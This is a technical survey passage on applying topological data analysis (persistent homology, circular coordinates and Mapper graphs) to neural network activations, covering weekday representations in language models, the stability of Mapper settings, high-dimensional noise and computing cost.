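Many curved features aren't loops. The curve for temperature, for example, runs from cold to hot without returning to its start, so it has no H1 bar, and an analyst who looked only for loops would miss it.

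### Seven points or a continuous ring

Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 form a loop at a threshold of 0.87, and it lasts until 1.95. A densely filled circle of the same size has a loop from nearly 0 to 1.73. Both loops last over a wide range of thresholds, so a persistent loop doesn't show that anything lies between the seven points. The threshold at which the loop appears, called its birth, is more informative because it is much higher when there are large gaps between points.

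This matters for weekdays because Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on" shifted a day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" shifted it towards the next. Bhalla and colleagues also found that moving an activation from one weekday to the next changed the network's output smoothly.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states. When they moved activations around the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they did the same in layer 28, close to the output, so a smooth change from steering in a late layer is weak evidence for a continuous representation.

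They also reproduced the time-of-day shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the network's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far away from the circle, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

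Ordinary text didn't fill the gaps either. Across excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed that common shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and the activations formed seven distinct groups.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't fully understand why activations are less sensitive in some regions, so the evidence from steering is weaker than the evidence from time of day and ordinary text. Weekdays also have only seven values, so a continuous quantity such as colour could give a different result.

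### From a loop to a variable

A barcode alone doesn't show which neurons form a loop or which variable changes around it. Most programs can also return a representative cycle, a closed path through the points around the hole, but this cycle isn't unique.

In the ring of twelve neurons, neurons two places apart become linked at a threshold of 0.50, and each such link forms a filled triangle with the neuron between them. Moving a route across a filled triangle doesn't change which hole it goes around, so the route through all twelve neurons represents the same loop as the route through the six even-numbered neurons or the route through the six odd-numbered ones. The even and odd routes are equally short and share no neurons, so choosing the shortest route doesn't determine which neurons to report.

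Circular coordinates avoid choosing a route by giving every point an angle. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson introduced the method in 2011. It uses cohomology, a counterpart of homology that assigns numbers to links:

1. Choose a loop and a threshold at which it exists.
2. Give each link from point i to point j a whole number βᵢⱼ, with the sign reversed in the other direction. The numbers must add up to 0 around every filled triangle and to 1 around the loop.
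3. Find a value fᵢ for each point that makes Σ(βᵢⱼ + fⱼ − fᵢ)² as small as possible. This spreads the total of 1 as evenly as it can over the links.
4. Keep only the part of each fᵢ after the decimal point, and read it as a fraction of a full turn.

For the corners of a square, we can put 1 on one side and 0 on the other three. Spreading the 1 around the loop to make the sum of squares as small as possible gives every side ¼, so the corners are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Putting the 1 on a different side changes only the starting point. Data with several loops need several coordinates. *CANNs* (2026), a toolkit for studying networks that store positions on rings and similar shapes, uses one coordinate for cells that track head direction and two for grid cells, whose activity lies on a torus.

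The angle still has no meaning in terms of the outside world. To supply one, an analyst can colour the points by different variables and see which changes steadily around the loop. CIRCOL, which Grande and Meilă (2026) present in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, automates this comparison. The user supplies a list of candidate variables, each measured as an angle. For every link, CIRCOL takes the candidate's change ωᵢⱼ, between minus half a turn and half a turn, and compares it with αᵢⱼ, the evenly spread value from step 3. With one loop, the comparison is

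winding = Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼωᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼαᵢⱼ²,

where the weights wᵢⱼ correct for uneven sampling. (The same weights apply in step 3.) A winding of 1 means that the variable makes one full turn around the loop, and 0 means that it doesn't go around. CIRCOL also gives each candidate a cost, Σ wᵢⱼωᵢⱼ², which is higher for variables that change abruptly. It then selects the cheapest set of candidates that accounts for all the loops.

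On an artificial circle, the candidates included the true angle θ as well as 2θ and 3θ. The latter two had windings of about 2 and 3 and penalties about four and nine times as large as that of θ, so CIRCOL selected θ. On a torus, it selected the two basic angles. For simulated ethanol molecules, it found two loops and matched each to the rotation of part of the molecule, without using the correct answers.

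The most relevant test for neurons used a recording of a mouse's head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the animal faces a particular way. Each point was a moment in the recording, placed according to the cells' activity. When the mouse's tracked head direction was a candidate, its winding was close to 1. Grande and Meilă then removed head direction from the candidates and picked seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. They made one candidate from each of the 360 possible circular orders of these cells, and CIRCOL selected the correct order. A random guess would be right one time in 360, so this is impressive, although it is one set of cells from one recording.

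CIRCOL needs a clear loop and can only choose from the variables on the list. For a ring of neurons in an image network, the obvious candidate would be each neuron's preferred orientation, but Grande and Meilă didn't test artificial networks. Similar candidates would also be hard to tell apart. The day of the week and the hour of the week both go around once every seven days, so both would have a winding of about 1 on a weekday loop. CIRCOL would select the smoother one, which may not be the one the network uses.

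## Mapper graphs of activations and attributions

Persistent homology detects loops but not forks. A letter Y is connected and encloses no hole, so its barcode looks much like that of a straight line. Mapper, an algorithm that Gurjeet Singh, Facundo Mémoli and Gunnar Carlsson introduced in 2007, summarises a point cloud as a graph that can show forks.

### A fork among ten images

Suppose ten images pass through a layer of two neurons. Images 1 to 4 produce the activations (0, 3), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 3). Images 5 to 7 produce (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6), and images 8 to 10 produce (4, 2), (5, 1) and (6, 0). The points form a Y lying on its side, with images 1 to 4 as the stem. Mapper has four steps:

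1. Choose a function, called the lens, that gives each point a number. Here it is the first neuron's activation, which runs from 0 to 6.
2. Cover the range of the lens with overlapping intervals. Three equal intervals that overlap by 25% of their length run from 0 to 2.4, from 1.8 to 4.2 and from 3.6 to 6.
3. Cluster the points in each interval separately. With single linkage and a cutoff of 1.5, the first interval gives the cluster {1, 2, 3}, the second gives {3, 4, 5, 8}, and the third gives {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9, 10}.
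4. Draw a node for each cluster, and an edge between any two clusters that share a point.

Image 3 links the first two nodes, and images 5 and 8 link the second node to the last two, so the graph forks at the second node.

The barcode of the same ten points has no loops, and its components have all merged by a threshold of 1.41, so it doesn't show the fork. A Mapper graph also lists the members of every node, which a barcode doesn't. But a Mapper graph has no built-in measure of persistence, because it uses only one set of intervals and one clustering cutoff.

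A node is also not a cluster in the sense used so far. Image 4 is as close to image 3 as image 2 is, but it is left out of the node containing images 1, 2 and 3 only because the first interval ends at 2.4.

### How the settings create and remove the fork

| Lens | Intervals | Overlap | Cutoff | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first neuron | 3 | 25% | 1.5 | fork |
| first neuron | 2 | 25% | 1.5 | two linked nodes |
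| first neuron | 4 | 25% | 1.5 | four separate pieces |
| first neuron | 6 | 25% | 1.5 | fork with longer arms |
| first neuron | 3 | 60% | 1.5 | triangle |
| first neuron | 3 | 25% | 2 | chain of three nodes |
| second neuron | 3 | 25% | 1.5 | chain of three nodes |

With two intervals, the second starts at 2.57 and includes image 4, which connects the arms into a single cluster. With four intervals, some overlaps contain no images, so the graph is disconnected. With six intervals, the graph forks again.

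An overlap of 60% also puts image 4 in the last interval and removes the fork. Because the overlap is more than half, the first and third intervals intersect. All three nodes contain image 4, so the graph is a triangle, which looks like a loop that the data don't have.

Raising the cutoff to 2 joins images 5 and 8, which connects the two arms. Using the second neuron as the lens also removes the fork, because all four stem images have the same activation on that neuron and the whole stem ends up inside the middle node.

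The graph of a larger sample wouldn't split into disconnected pieces so easily at four intervals, but a thin branch with few points can split much as these ten images do.

### Forks in image networks

Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019) made the best-known use of Mapper on activations in *TopoAct*, a browsing tool they applied to the image network InceptionV1. They ran 300,000 photographs through the network. Because a convolutional layer responds at many positions in each photograph, they recorded every filter's activation at one position chosen at random. Each point in their data therefore represents a piece of a photograph rather than a neuron.

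The lens was the length of the activation vector, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Each graph used 70 intervals with an overlap of 20%, 30% or 50%, and DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method related to HDBSCAN. The three overlaps, two ways of setting the DBSCAN cutoff and nine layers gave 54 graphs.

In a middle layer, a node of 381 activations splits into two branches, one mostly of animal legs and the other of human faces. The node at the fork includes photographs of rugby players and elephants, which show both legs and faces. In a later layer, a fork separates the faces of birds from those of mammals. Rathore and colleagues also found loops, including one of six nodes that passes through the fur, noses, ears and eyes of dogs and foxes.

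To check that the leg-face fork wasn't spurious, they took about 86,000 activations from the region around it and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. The activations in the fork stood apart from their neighbours, but this doesn't show that such forks are rare. DBSCAN had already selected these points for being close together, and a search through 54 graphs of random data might also turn up some forks.

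The examples also use different settings. In one layer of ResNet-18, a second image network, Rathore and colleagues show a fork between horses and deer with 40 intervals and a 20% overlap, and a fork between frogs and cats with 100 intervals and a 40% overlap. A reader can't tell whether either fork would appear under the other's settings. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that users "may simply tune the parameters until they see what they want to see".

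In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) used 40 intervals with a 25% overlap throughout. They chose these settings by hand and set the DBSCAN cutoff separately for each layer by a standard rule. To get their points, they ran 50,000 small photographs from ten classes through ResNet-18. In the last convolutional layer, short activation vectors from many classes formed a mixed centre, and longer ones formed branches that each contained a single class. This pattern was weaker in earlier layers.

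A node's purity is 1/c, where c is the number of classes in the node. Purity rose towards the end of the network. But this measure ignores proportions, so a node with 99 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as an even split. Smaller nodes also tend to contain fewer classes, so settings that produce smaller nodes can raise purity without any change in the network.

The lens probably explains part of the shape. Suppose two classes produce activations in perpendicular directions. Two vectors of length 1, one from each class, are 1.41 apart, while two of length 10 are 14.1 apart. With a cutoff of 5, the classes share a node up to a length of about 3.5 and split into branches beyond it. Doubling the cutoff moves the fork to about 7. The classes do point in different directions, but the lens and the cutoff produce the mixed centre and determine where the fork appears.

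Purvine and colleagues also added random noise to the photographs. The graphs looked stable under mild noise, and the classes became harder to separate as the noise increased. They judged this by eye. Noise also makes the network less accurate, so the experiment tests the network and the graph together.

Their Mapper graphs of the small photographs all come from one trained network. They argue that the underlying structure doesn't depend on the training run, because the distances between layers, measured with barcodes, followed nearly the same pattern in 100 networks trained from different seeds (the correlation was about 0.91). This is good evidence about the barcodes, but barcodes don't record forks, so we can't infer much from it about whether the same branches would appear in another network.

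### Forks in language models

Ballester and colleagues found that researchers have used TopoAct mostly on convolutional layers, but Rathore and colleagues also tried it on BERT, a language model. They built the graphs from the activations of 81,857 tokens in 4,780 sentences. In the last layer, a chain of nodes containing "me" and "my" splits into one branch for "me" and another for "my". The "my" branch also includes the "me" in "me bike", so the split seems to reflect the word's grammatical role and not just its spelling. In another layer, a fork separates uses of "in" for time from uses for place.

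These examples are more convincing than the animal-leg example because anyone can check the role of a word in a sentence. But they are still a selection from many graphs, and the researchers interpreted them only after seeing the graphs, with help from an expert in language processing. A systematic test would label every "in" as referring to time or place before building the graph, then measure how well the branches separate the labels.

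*When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) applies Mapper to the text embeddings of a model trained to recognise offensive language. An embedding is the list of activations that represents a text. The paper reports that the graph has separate regions and that the model's predictions are consistent within them. It measures both with scores such as the purity of each connected component, but warns that these scores don't directly reflect accuracy and that the graph is highly sensitive to the lens, intervals and clustering method. The paper covers a single dataset and calls for statistical validation, which would also help with the earlier results.

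### GALE and the choice of settings

*Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (Xenopoulos, Nonato and colleagues, 2022) uses Mapper to compare attribution methods. In its framework, GALE, each point is one input's list of attribution scores, and the lens is the model's predicted probability for that input. Because the graphs share this lens, they can be compared even when two methods produce scores on different scales or different numbers of scores.

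GALE also adds a measure of persistence, which Mapper lacks. It gives each node the average lens value of its points, then adds nodes and edges in order of that value, once upwards and once downwards. In the ten-image example, the downward pass adds the two arms at their average of 5 and merges them at 3.25, the average of the node where they meet, so the fork has a persistence of 1.75. This is the fork's length along the lens, not a range of distance thresholds.

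Xenopoulos and colleagues choose the number of intervals, the overlap and the clustering cutoff by trying a grid of combinations. For each combination, they resample the attributions 100 times and rebuild the graph each time. They then record the 95th percentile of the bottleneck distance between the original and resampled diagrams, and the 95th percentile of the number of connected components. They look for a combination that keeps both low.

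They tested this with LIME, an attribution method whose scores vary randomly between runs. They ran it 30 times on a diabetes dataset. The distances from one run's diagram to the other 29 added up to 0.38 on average with the chosen settings, compared with 2.70 with fixed settings. The average number of components fell from 36.4 to 4.3. The chosen settings gave smaller distances on four of the eight datasets, tied on two and did worse on two.

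These criteria favor stable, connected graphs, but a graph with one node is perfectly stable and connected. The search therefore needs to require a minimum level of detail in the graph, or be tested on data with a known answer.

Xenopoulos and colleagues ran two such tests. In one, a zero in any of five inputs determined the correct class, so a baseline of zero should distort the attributions. They combined three attribution methods with five baselines, and the three combinations that used zero stood out from the other twelve. In the other test, only four of six inputs mattered, and the diagrams for LIME correctly stopped changing once it could use four inputs.

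In a further comparison on 14 datasets, the diagrams for LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, were never more than 0.12 apart. The diagram for an explainable boosting machine, a model that produces its own attributions, was 0.45 from both on two of the datasets. The distance can't exceed 0.5 because probabilities run from 0 to 1, so this is a large difference. On two other datasets, all three distances rounded to 0.00, but similar diagrams don't guarantee similar explanations, because the diagrams don't record which inputs or scores lie in each branch. *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), a later visual tool, makes the members of a branch easier to examine by letting users compare Mapper graphs of attributions interactively.

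### What the stability theorems cover

The theory starts with a continuous shape and a continuous lens. The points that share a lens value form one or more connected pieces, and shrinking each piece to a single point gives the Reeb graph. For a solid Y with the first neuron as the lens, the Reeb graph is also a Y.

*Structure and Stability of the 1-Dimensional Mapper* (Carrière and Oudot, 2015) treats a Mapper graph as a pixelated Reeb graph. It predicts which branches and holes the Mapper graph will contain, and how stable each one is, from where the intervals lie relative to the lens values at which the shape changes. As the intervals get smaller, the Mapper graph converges to the Reeb graph.

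In the example, the arms separate at 3, so the fork appears only if some interval lies entirely above 3. With three intervals and a 25% overlap, the last interval starts at 3.6, and the fork would remain under any shift that kept that interval's start above 3. With a 60% overlap, the last interval starts at 2.67 and the fork disappears.

With four intervals, the last one starts at 4.15, so a solid Y would keep its fork, but the graph of ten images broke into four pieces. The theory for continuous shapes doesn't cover this failure, because a continuous shape has no gaps between its points. The theory also uses exact connected pieces instead of a clustering rule, so it doesn't cover the change in cutoff from 1.5 to 2.

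Later statistical results apply to samples, but they assume that the points come from a well-behaved distribution and that the sample is large enough. Rathore and colleagues concluded that they couldn't verify either assumption for their 300,000 activations.

Multiscale Mapper, which Tamal Dey, Facundo Mémoli and Yusu Wang introduced in 2016, uses a sequence of increasingly coarse covers instead of a single set of intervals, and records the components and loops that persist through the sequence. For example, we can widen every interval by a distance *a* at both ends and let *a* grow. Two sequences are η-interleaved if every set in either sequence at scale *a* fits inside a set in the other at scale *a* + η. If the starting intervals differ by at most 0.1 at each end, the sequences are 0.1-interleaved, and the bottleneck distance between their persistence diagrams is at most 0.1.

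Paluzo-Hidalgo (2025), in *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons*, extends this result to all the layers of a simple network. The method covers the range of the network's output, then works backwards. For each set in one layer's cover, it finds all the points in the previous layer that the network sends into that set, and divides them into connected pieces. These pieces form the previous layer's cover. If two sequences of output covers are η-interleaved, then

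d_B ≤ η

in every layer, however many layers there are.

The theorem requires both sequences to start at the same scale and the sets it traces back to have finitely many pieces. Paluzo-Hidalgo points out that tracing them back exactly is difficult or impossible in practice, so programs use clustering or a graph of nearby points instead. The bound doesn't include the error this introduces, and it doesn't cover a new sample, a different lens or a retrained network. Because the diagrams record only components and loops, the bound also gives no guarantee for a fork.

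In the experiments, a small network learned to separate two concentric circles of points. Following the points from the input layer to the hidden layer showed that only one loop continued, while the other disappeared and a new one appeared. The barcodes alone would suggest that both circles survived, because each layer had two long H1 bars. The result depends on one distance threshold per layer, which Paluzo-Hidalgo chose after looking at the barcodes.

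### What to ask of a published graph

A paper that presents a Mapper branch should report the lens, intervals, overlap and clustering rule, and how many other combinations the researchers tried. The branch should appear across a range of nearby settings, and that range should be the same for every branch in the paper. A first check of the leg-face fork would be to look for it in the other five graphs that Rathore and colleagues made of that layer.

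The branch should also reappear with mostly the same members when the researchers resample the inputs. They can measure the overlap in members with the Jaccard index, as for clusters. GALE's diagram distance isn't enough, because two graphs can have the same diagram but different members.

Researchers should then run the whole procedure on artificial data and count how often it produces a branch at least as long as the one they observed. Normally distributed data with the same covariance as the real data would suit this test, because the points are inputs. When the lens is the length of the activation vector, the artificial data also show how much branching the lens produces by itself.

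None of these studies uses neurons as points, so a claim about neurons needs a different graph. An analyst could build one with each neuron's activation profile as a point and its firing rate as the lens, then apply the same checks.

A single node needs one more check, because the ends of an interval may have cut it out of a larger group. The analyst can shift all the intervals and see whether the group remains, or look up the group's lifetime in the merge tree of all the points. In the ten-image example, images 1 to 3 join at a threshold of 1, and image 4 joins them at the same threshold, so their lifetime is zero. But the lifetime test would wrongly reject a branch such as images 5 to 7, which form one arm of the Y. Their lifetime is also zero, because they join the stem at the same threshold at which they join one another.

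## High-dimensional noise, outliers and computing cost

Barcodes, merge trees and Mapper graphs all start from distances between points. When points have many coordinates, small random errors in each coordinate can add up to a distance error larger than the structure the analyst is looking for.

### A noisy circle in 50 dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, demonstrated this with points on a circle of radius 1. They placed the circle in a space of 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. That is small compared with the circle, but it accumulates over the coordinates. The typical distance between the noise vectors of two points is

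0.25 × √(2 × 50) = 2.5,

which is more than the circle's diameter of 2.

The stability theorem still holds, but it no longer guarantees that the circle's loop survives. Two neighbouring points on the circle are almost 0 apart before the noise and about 2.5 apart after it, so e, the largest change in any distance, is at least 2.5. The theorem guarantees survival only for loops that last longer than 2e, which is at least 5, and the circle's loop lasts about 1.73.

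The noise is nearly at right angles to the line between any two points, so points that were a distance δ apart end up about √(δ² + 2.5²) apart. The table gives the corresponding distances for 2, 20 and 50 dimensions, and what Damrich and colleagues saw as they increased the noise.

| Dimensions | Neighbouring points | Opposite points | Effect of more noise on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 | dies earlier |
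| 20 | 1.58 | 2.55 | is born later |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 | is born later and dies later, then disappears among accidental loops |

In two dimensions, the noise pushes a few points towards the middle of the circle, where they help to fill the hole. In 50 dimensions, the noise leaves every point about 2 from the centre, so the middle stays empty, but the loop still disappears because all the distances between points become similar. These distances also vary by about 0.25 to 0.3 from pair to pair, so two opposite points end up closer together than two neighbours about 3% of the time. At this noise level, Damrich and colleagues found no persistent loop beyond about 30 dimensions with ordinary Euclidean distances.

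### What happens to clusters

In *Curse of dimensionality on persistence diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens to a fixed number of points as the number of dimensions d grows without bound. They assume that only a fixed number of coordinates carry structure, while every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The points then approach the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, like an equilateral triangle or regular tetrahedron.

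Every H0 death therefore drifts towards σ√(2d), so all the H0 bars become long, as they do for unrelated neurons. The points that represent loops stay within a limited distance of the diagonal of the persistence diagram, but they move along it, further from their true positions as d grows.

In high dimensions, even very little noise per coordinate can move points farther apart than the distance between neighbours. In a numerical test, Hiraoka and colleagues scattered 500 points over a square with sides of length 2 and added noise of about 0.003 to each coordinate. Without the noise, nearest neighbours are typically about 0.05 apart. The noise alone separates two points by about 0.14 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.45 in 10,000.

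Noise disrupts clusters as much as it does loops. Suppose 1,000 images form two groups of 500. Without noise, all the images in a group are at a single point, and the two points are 2 apart, so each group lasts from threshold 0 to 2. With noise of 0.25 in each of 50 dimensions, the first link between the groups typically appears at a threshold of about 2.0, but the last members of each group don't join it until about 2.3. The merge tree therefore never contains either group as a complete cluster.

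The distances still distinguish the groups, since images in the same group are about 2.5 apart on average and those in different groups about 3.2. K-means with two clusters would separate the groups almost perfectly. Single linkage fails to separate them because it depends on the closest of 250,000 pairs between the groups, and one unusually close pair is enough to cause chaining.

### More inputs don't simply add noise

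In these examples, each point is an input and each coordinate is a neuron. When the points are neurons, each input is a dimension, and the recommendation in earlier sections was to use as many inputs as possible. The two recommendations are compatible because additional inputs usually add signal as well as noise.

Suppose two neurons' activations each consist of a signal with variance S plus independent noise with variance N. (A trained network usually gives the same activation each time for the same input, so "noise" here means variation unrelated to the signal.) If the signals have a correlation of ρ, the measured correlation approaches

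ρ · S / (S + N)

as the number of inputs grows. With ρ at 0.9, S at 1 and N at 0.25, the limit is 0.72. The noise weakens the correlation, but 100,000 inputs weaken it no more than 1,000 do, and they reduce the sampling error.

But the correlation falls if the two neurons produce only noise on the new inputs. If the analyst adds 9,000 such inputs to the original 1,000, the average signal variance falls to 0.1 and the correlation to about 0.26. So although a layer of 100 neurons recorded on 10,000 inputs has few points and many dimensions, the result of Hiraoka and colleagues applies to it only if most of the inputs carry no signal.

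Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) are more optimistic in *How high is 'high'?*, which models each coordinate as a random function. Their "ambient intrinsic dimension" measures how much the data vary over independent directions. If it is much larger than log n, where n is the number of points, persistence diagrams can reveal the hidden shape. For 1,000 points, log n is about 7. Having many dimensions can therefore help when they carry information about the shape, but 48 of the 50 dimensions in the circle example added only noise. A review, *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026), similarly concludes that topology is useful for high-dimensional data only when the chosen representation preserves the underlying geometry.

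### Distances from random walks

Even when noise makes all distances similar, a point's nearest neighbours still tend to come from the right part of the shape. Damrich and colleagues therefore link two points if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. They then measure how easily a random walker gets from one point to another along these links.

One such measure is effective resistance, named after the electrical resistance between two points in a network of wires. In its corrected form, it is

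Rᵢⱼ = (Hᵢⱼ + Hⱼᵢ)/V − 1/nᵢ − 1/nⱼ + 2aᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ).

Hᵢⱼ is the average number of steps a walker takes to reach j from i, nᵢ is the number of links at i, and V is the sum of nᵢ over all points. The value aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The subtractions matter because, in a large graph, the first term is close to 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ, which depends only on how many links i and j have.

Diffusion distance instead compares where a walker starting at i and another starting at j are likely to be after t steps. The corrected effective resistance combines the diffusion distances for all but the shortest times, so it doesn't require choosing t.

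Both measures take many routes into account, so one stray link has little effect. Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a neighbour graph of 1,000 points on a noisy circle. The links made the shortest paths across the circle much shorter but barely changed the effective resistance.

For a wider test, they compared twelve distances with the Euclidean one on five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a pair of eyeglasses, a sphere and a torus. Each shape had 1,000 points in up to 50 dimensions. If a shape has m true holes, the score is

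(pₘ − pₘ₊₁)/pₘ,

where pₘ is the persistence of the mth longest-lived feature. A score near 1 means that the m longest-lived features stand out clearly from the rest. They set the score to 0 if no feature's death was at least 1.25 times its birth.

For the circle in 50 dimensions, the score with Euclidean distance fell to 0 at a noise level of about 0.2. HDBSCAN's core distance and the shortest path through the neighbour graph did only slightly better. Effective resistance and diffusion distance scored nearly 1 up to a noise level of 0.3. They also did best on the other shapes except the torus, where effective resistance only matched Euclidean distance and diffusion distance did poorly until the sample was denser. In higher dimensions, both measures eventually failed too.

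Damrich and colleagues also analysed gene activity in six sets of cells with known loops, such as the cell division cycle. The random-walk distances scored highest on all six. For malaria parasites, which have two known cycles, they scored above 0.9, while the correlation distance failed to detect both cycles. Switching to correlations therefore does not solve the problem by itself when the points are cells or inputs.

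These scores use the best settings for each dataset, chosen with knowledge of the right answer. This favors methods with many settings to try, but effective resistance had only two and diffusion distance four. In a broader check, the random-walk distances beat the Euclidean distance at nearly all values of k from 4 to 150 and t from 2 to 256. So their advantage is unlikely to come from tuning.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem if the distances remain Euclidean. Damrich and colleagues matched loops between resamples and scored each loop by how reliably it reappeared. The top-scoring loop was never the true one with Euclidean distances and noise above 0.1, but it always was with diffusion distance. They could run only three resamples, but the result shows that a feature that reappears across resamples may still be an artefact of noisy distances.

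They tested the method on loops and voids, not clusters, and suggest applying it to neural-network activations but have not done so. For clusters, the choice of k needs particular care. If a group has ten neurons and k is 15, each neuron must have at least six links outside the group. If k is too small, the graph may break into pieces before the analyst computes any persistence, and k then determines the clusters.

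### Principal components and outliers

Another remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions along which the data vary most. Hiraoka and colleagues study a normalized version that also rescales the data to vary equally along each of these directions. They prove that normalized PCA stops the persistence diagram from drifting away without limit as the dimension grows.

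But their proof also shows that, with few points, the diagram of the reduced data approaches the one that the same procedure would produce from the noise alone. The diagram can therefore be close to the correct one without containing any information about the original shape.

PCA works much better with more points. In the example with 1,000 points and 50 dimensions, the variance is about 0.56 along each of the circle's two directions and 0.06 in every other direction, so PCA can easily find the circle's plane. In tests by Damrich and colleagues, PCA did about as well as effective resistance on the circle but worse on the linked circles and the eyeglasses. Keeping too many directions left noise in the data, while keeping too few destroyed the shape. The normalization brought no consistent benefit.

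Outliers are mainly a problem in low dimensions. For example, one extra point at the centre of a dense, noiseless circle of radius 1 links to all the others at threshold 1, so the loop ends at 1 instead of 1.73.

Distance to measure (DTM) delays such points. It gives each point a value m, typically the root mean square distance to its k nearest neighbours, so outliers have high values. In one version, points i and j link at

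(mᵢ + mⱼ + dᵢⱼ)/2,

or at the larger of mᵢ and mⱼ if dᵢⱼ is no more than the difference between them. On the dense circle, m is close to 0 and every threshold is halved, so the loop ends at about 0.87. The point at the centre has an m of 1 and links to the others only at 1, after the loop has already ended, so it no longer has any effect.

Damrich and colleagues confirmed this advantage in two dimensions. Adding 50 outliers to 1,000 noisy points on a circle harmed the Euclidean results, while DTM kept a top score even with 200 outliers. In 50 dimensions, outliers rarely land near the middle of the circle, but DTM failed because of the noise. When all distances are similar, all points have similar values of m, so none stand out as outliers for DTM to delay. DTM also scores lower because adding a similar amount to a loop's birth and death lowers their ratio, which the scoring rule uses.

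*Topological Inference for degree-Cech complexes* (2026) treats background noise spread evenly over the whole space as a harder case, for which a natural remedy is to remove points in sparse regions. Such noise is also a main reason to vary distance and density together, as Rolle and Scoccola do. In *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) use a grid and a threshold to remove this noise and shrink the dataset in one pass. They prove a bound on the resulting error for randomly scattered noise. However, grids work best in few dimensions. Dividing each of 50 coordinates into two intervals gives about 10¹⁵ cells, so most points would be alone in their cells.

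| Remedy | Main use | Settings to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Effective resistance | noise in many dimensions, some outliers | number of neighbours k |
| Diffusion distance | noise in many dimensions | k and number of steps t |
| Normalized PCA | noise, when there are enough points | number of directions kept |
| Distance to measure | outliers in few dimensions | k, the type of average, and how to combine it with distance |

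An analyst who uses one of these remedies should vary its settings, just as she varies the distance and the linkage, and repeat the whole procedure on artificial data from her null model.

### Why loops cost more than clusters

The amount of computation for H0 is almost proportional to the number of pairs of points. Finding loops also requires the triangles, whose number grows with the cube of the number of points.

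| Points | Pairs | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 167 billion |

Recording the three corners of each triangle for 10,000 points, at four bytes per corner, would take about two terabytes. Programs such as Ripser, which Damrich and colleagues used, avoid storing most of the triangles, but the running time still rises steeply. Their loop computation took about 12 seconds for 1,000 points on a circle and 117 seconds for 2,000. At that rate of growth, 10,000 points would take about six hours, provided the computer had enough memory. In the theoretical worst case, the time for loops grows with the sixth power of the number of points. Voids take even longer to compute. For 1,000 points on a sphere, loops took 1.3 seconds and voids took more than an hour.

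Computing effective resistance adds little time: it took 0.17 seconds for 1,000 points. Tied distances can add more, because many triangles then enter at the same threshold. There may be many ties if the analyst records SAE features only as firing or not firing.

Null models multiply the computing time. Testing for loops among 1,000 neurons against 799 artificial tables, the number needed earlier for a Bonferroni correction over 40 tests, would take under three hours. The same test for 10,000 neurons, at six hours per table, would take about 200 days on one processor.

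H0 is still practical to compute for much larger collections. A dictionary of 131,000 SAE features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and storing their distances at four bytes each would take 34 gigabytes. But Prim's algorithm, a standard way to build a minimum spanning tree, needs the distances from only one feature at a time, so the analyst never has to store the full table.

### Subsamples and landmarks

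The usual way to make computing loops feasible is to analyse fewer points. Damrich and colleagues reduced every set of more than 4,000 cells to 1,000. Such sampling is reasonable for a cycle that runs through most of the cells, but it can remove a small neuron cluster. If an analyst picks 1,000 of a layer's 10,000 neurons at random, the sample will include on average one member of a ten-neuron cluster, and the chance of including at least three is only 7%. If the cluster doesn't appear in the sample, she learns almost nothing about whether the layer contains it.

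Landmarks are points chosen to cover the data more evenly. A common method starts with any point and repeatedly adds the one furthest from those already chosen. This favours outliers, and a tight cluster of ten neurons may get only one landmark, which loses the cluster's internal structure.

If every neuron is within r of a landmark, and the distances obey the triangle inequality, any loop that lasts longer than 4r in the full layer is guaranteed to appear among the landmarks too. This is because replacing each neuron with its nearest landmark changes no distance by more than 2r. But under √(1 − ρ²), no distance exceeds 1, so the guarantee covers no loops unless r is below 0.25. Every neuron would then need an absolute correlation of at least 0.97 with some landmark. In a layer of mostly unrelated neurons, nearly all of them would have to be landmarks.

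An analyst can keep more information by computing the distances on all the points before subsampling, because the distances then reflect links through points left out of the sample. Damrich and colleagues recommend exploring this approach for random-walk distances. The sample may still miss small groups.

It is usually better to find neuron clusters by computing H0 on the whole layer, then look for loops only inside selected clusters. A cluster of 300 neurons has about 4.5 million triangles, few enough to repeat the computation on hundreds of artificial tables. The analyst can then report which clusters she searched for loops, but she would miss any loop that passes through several of them.

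## Whether a persistent cluster matters to what the network does

Persistence and stability describe how neurons respond to inputs. Neurons that respond alike don't necessarily do a job together.

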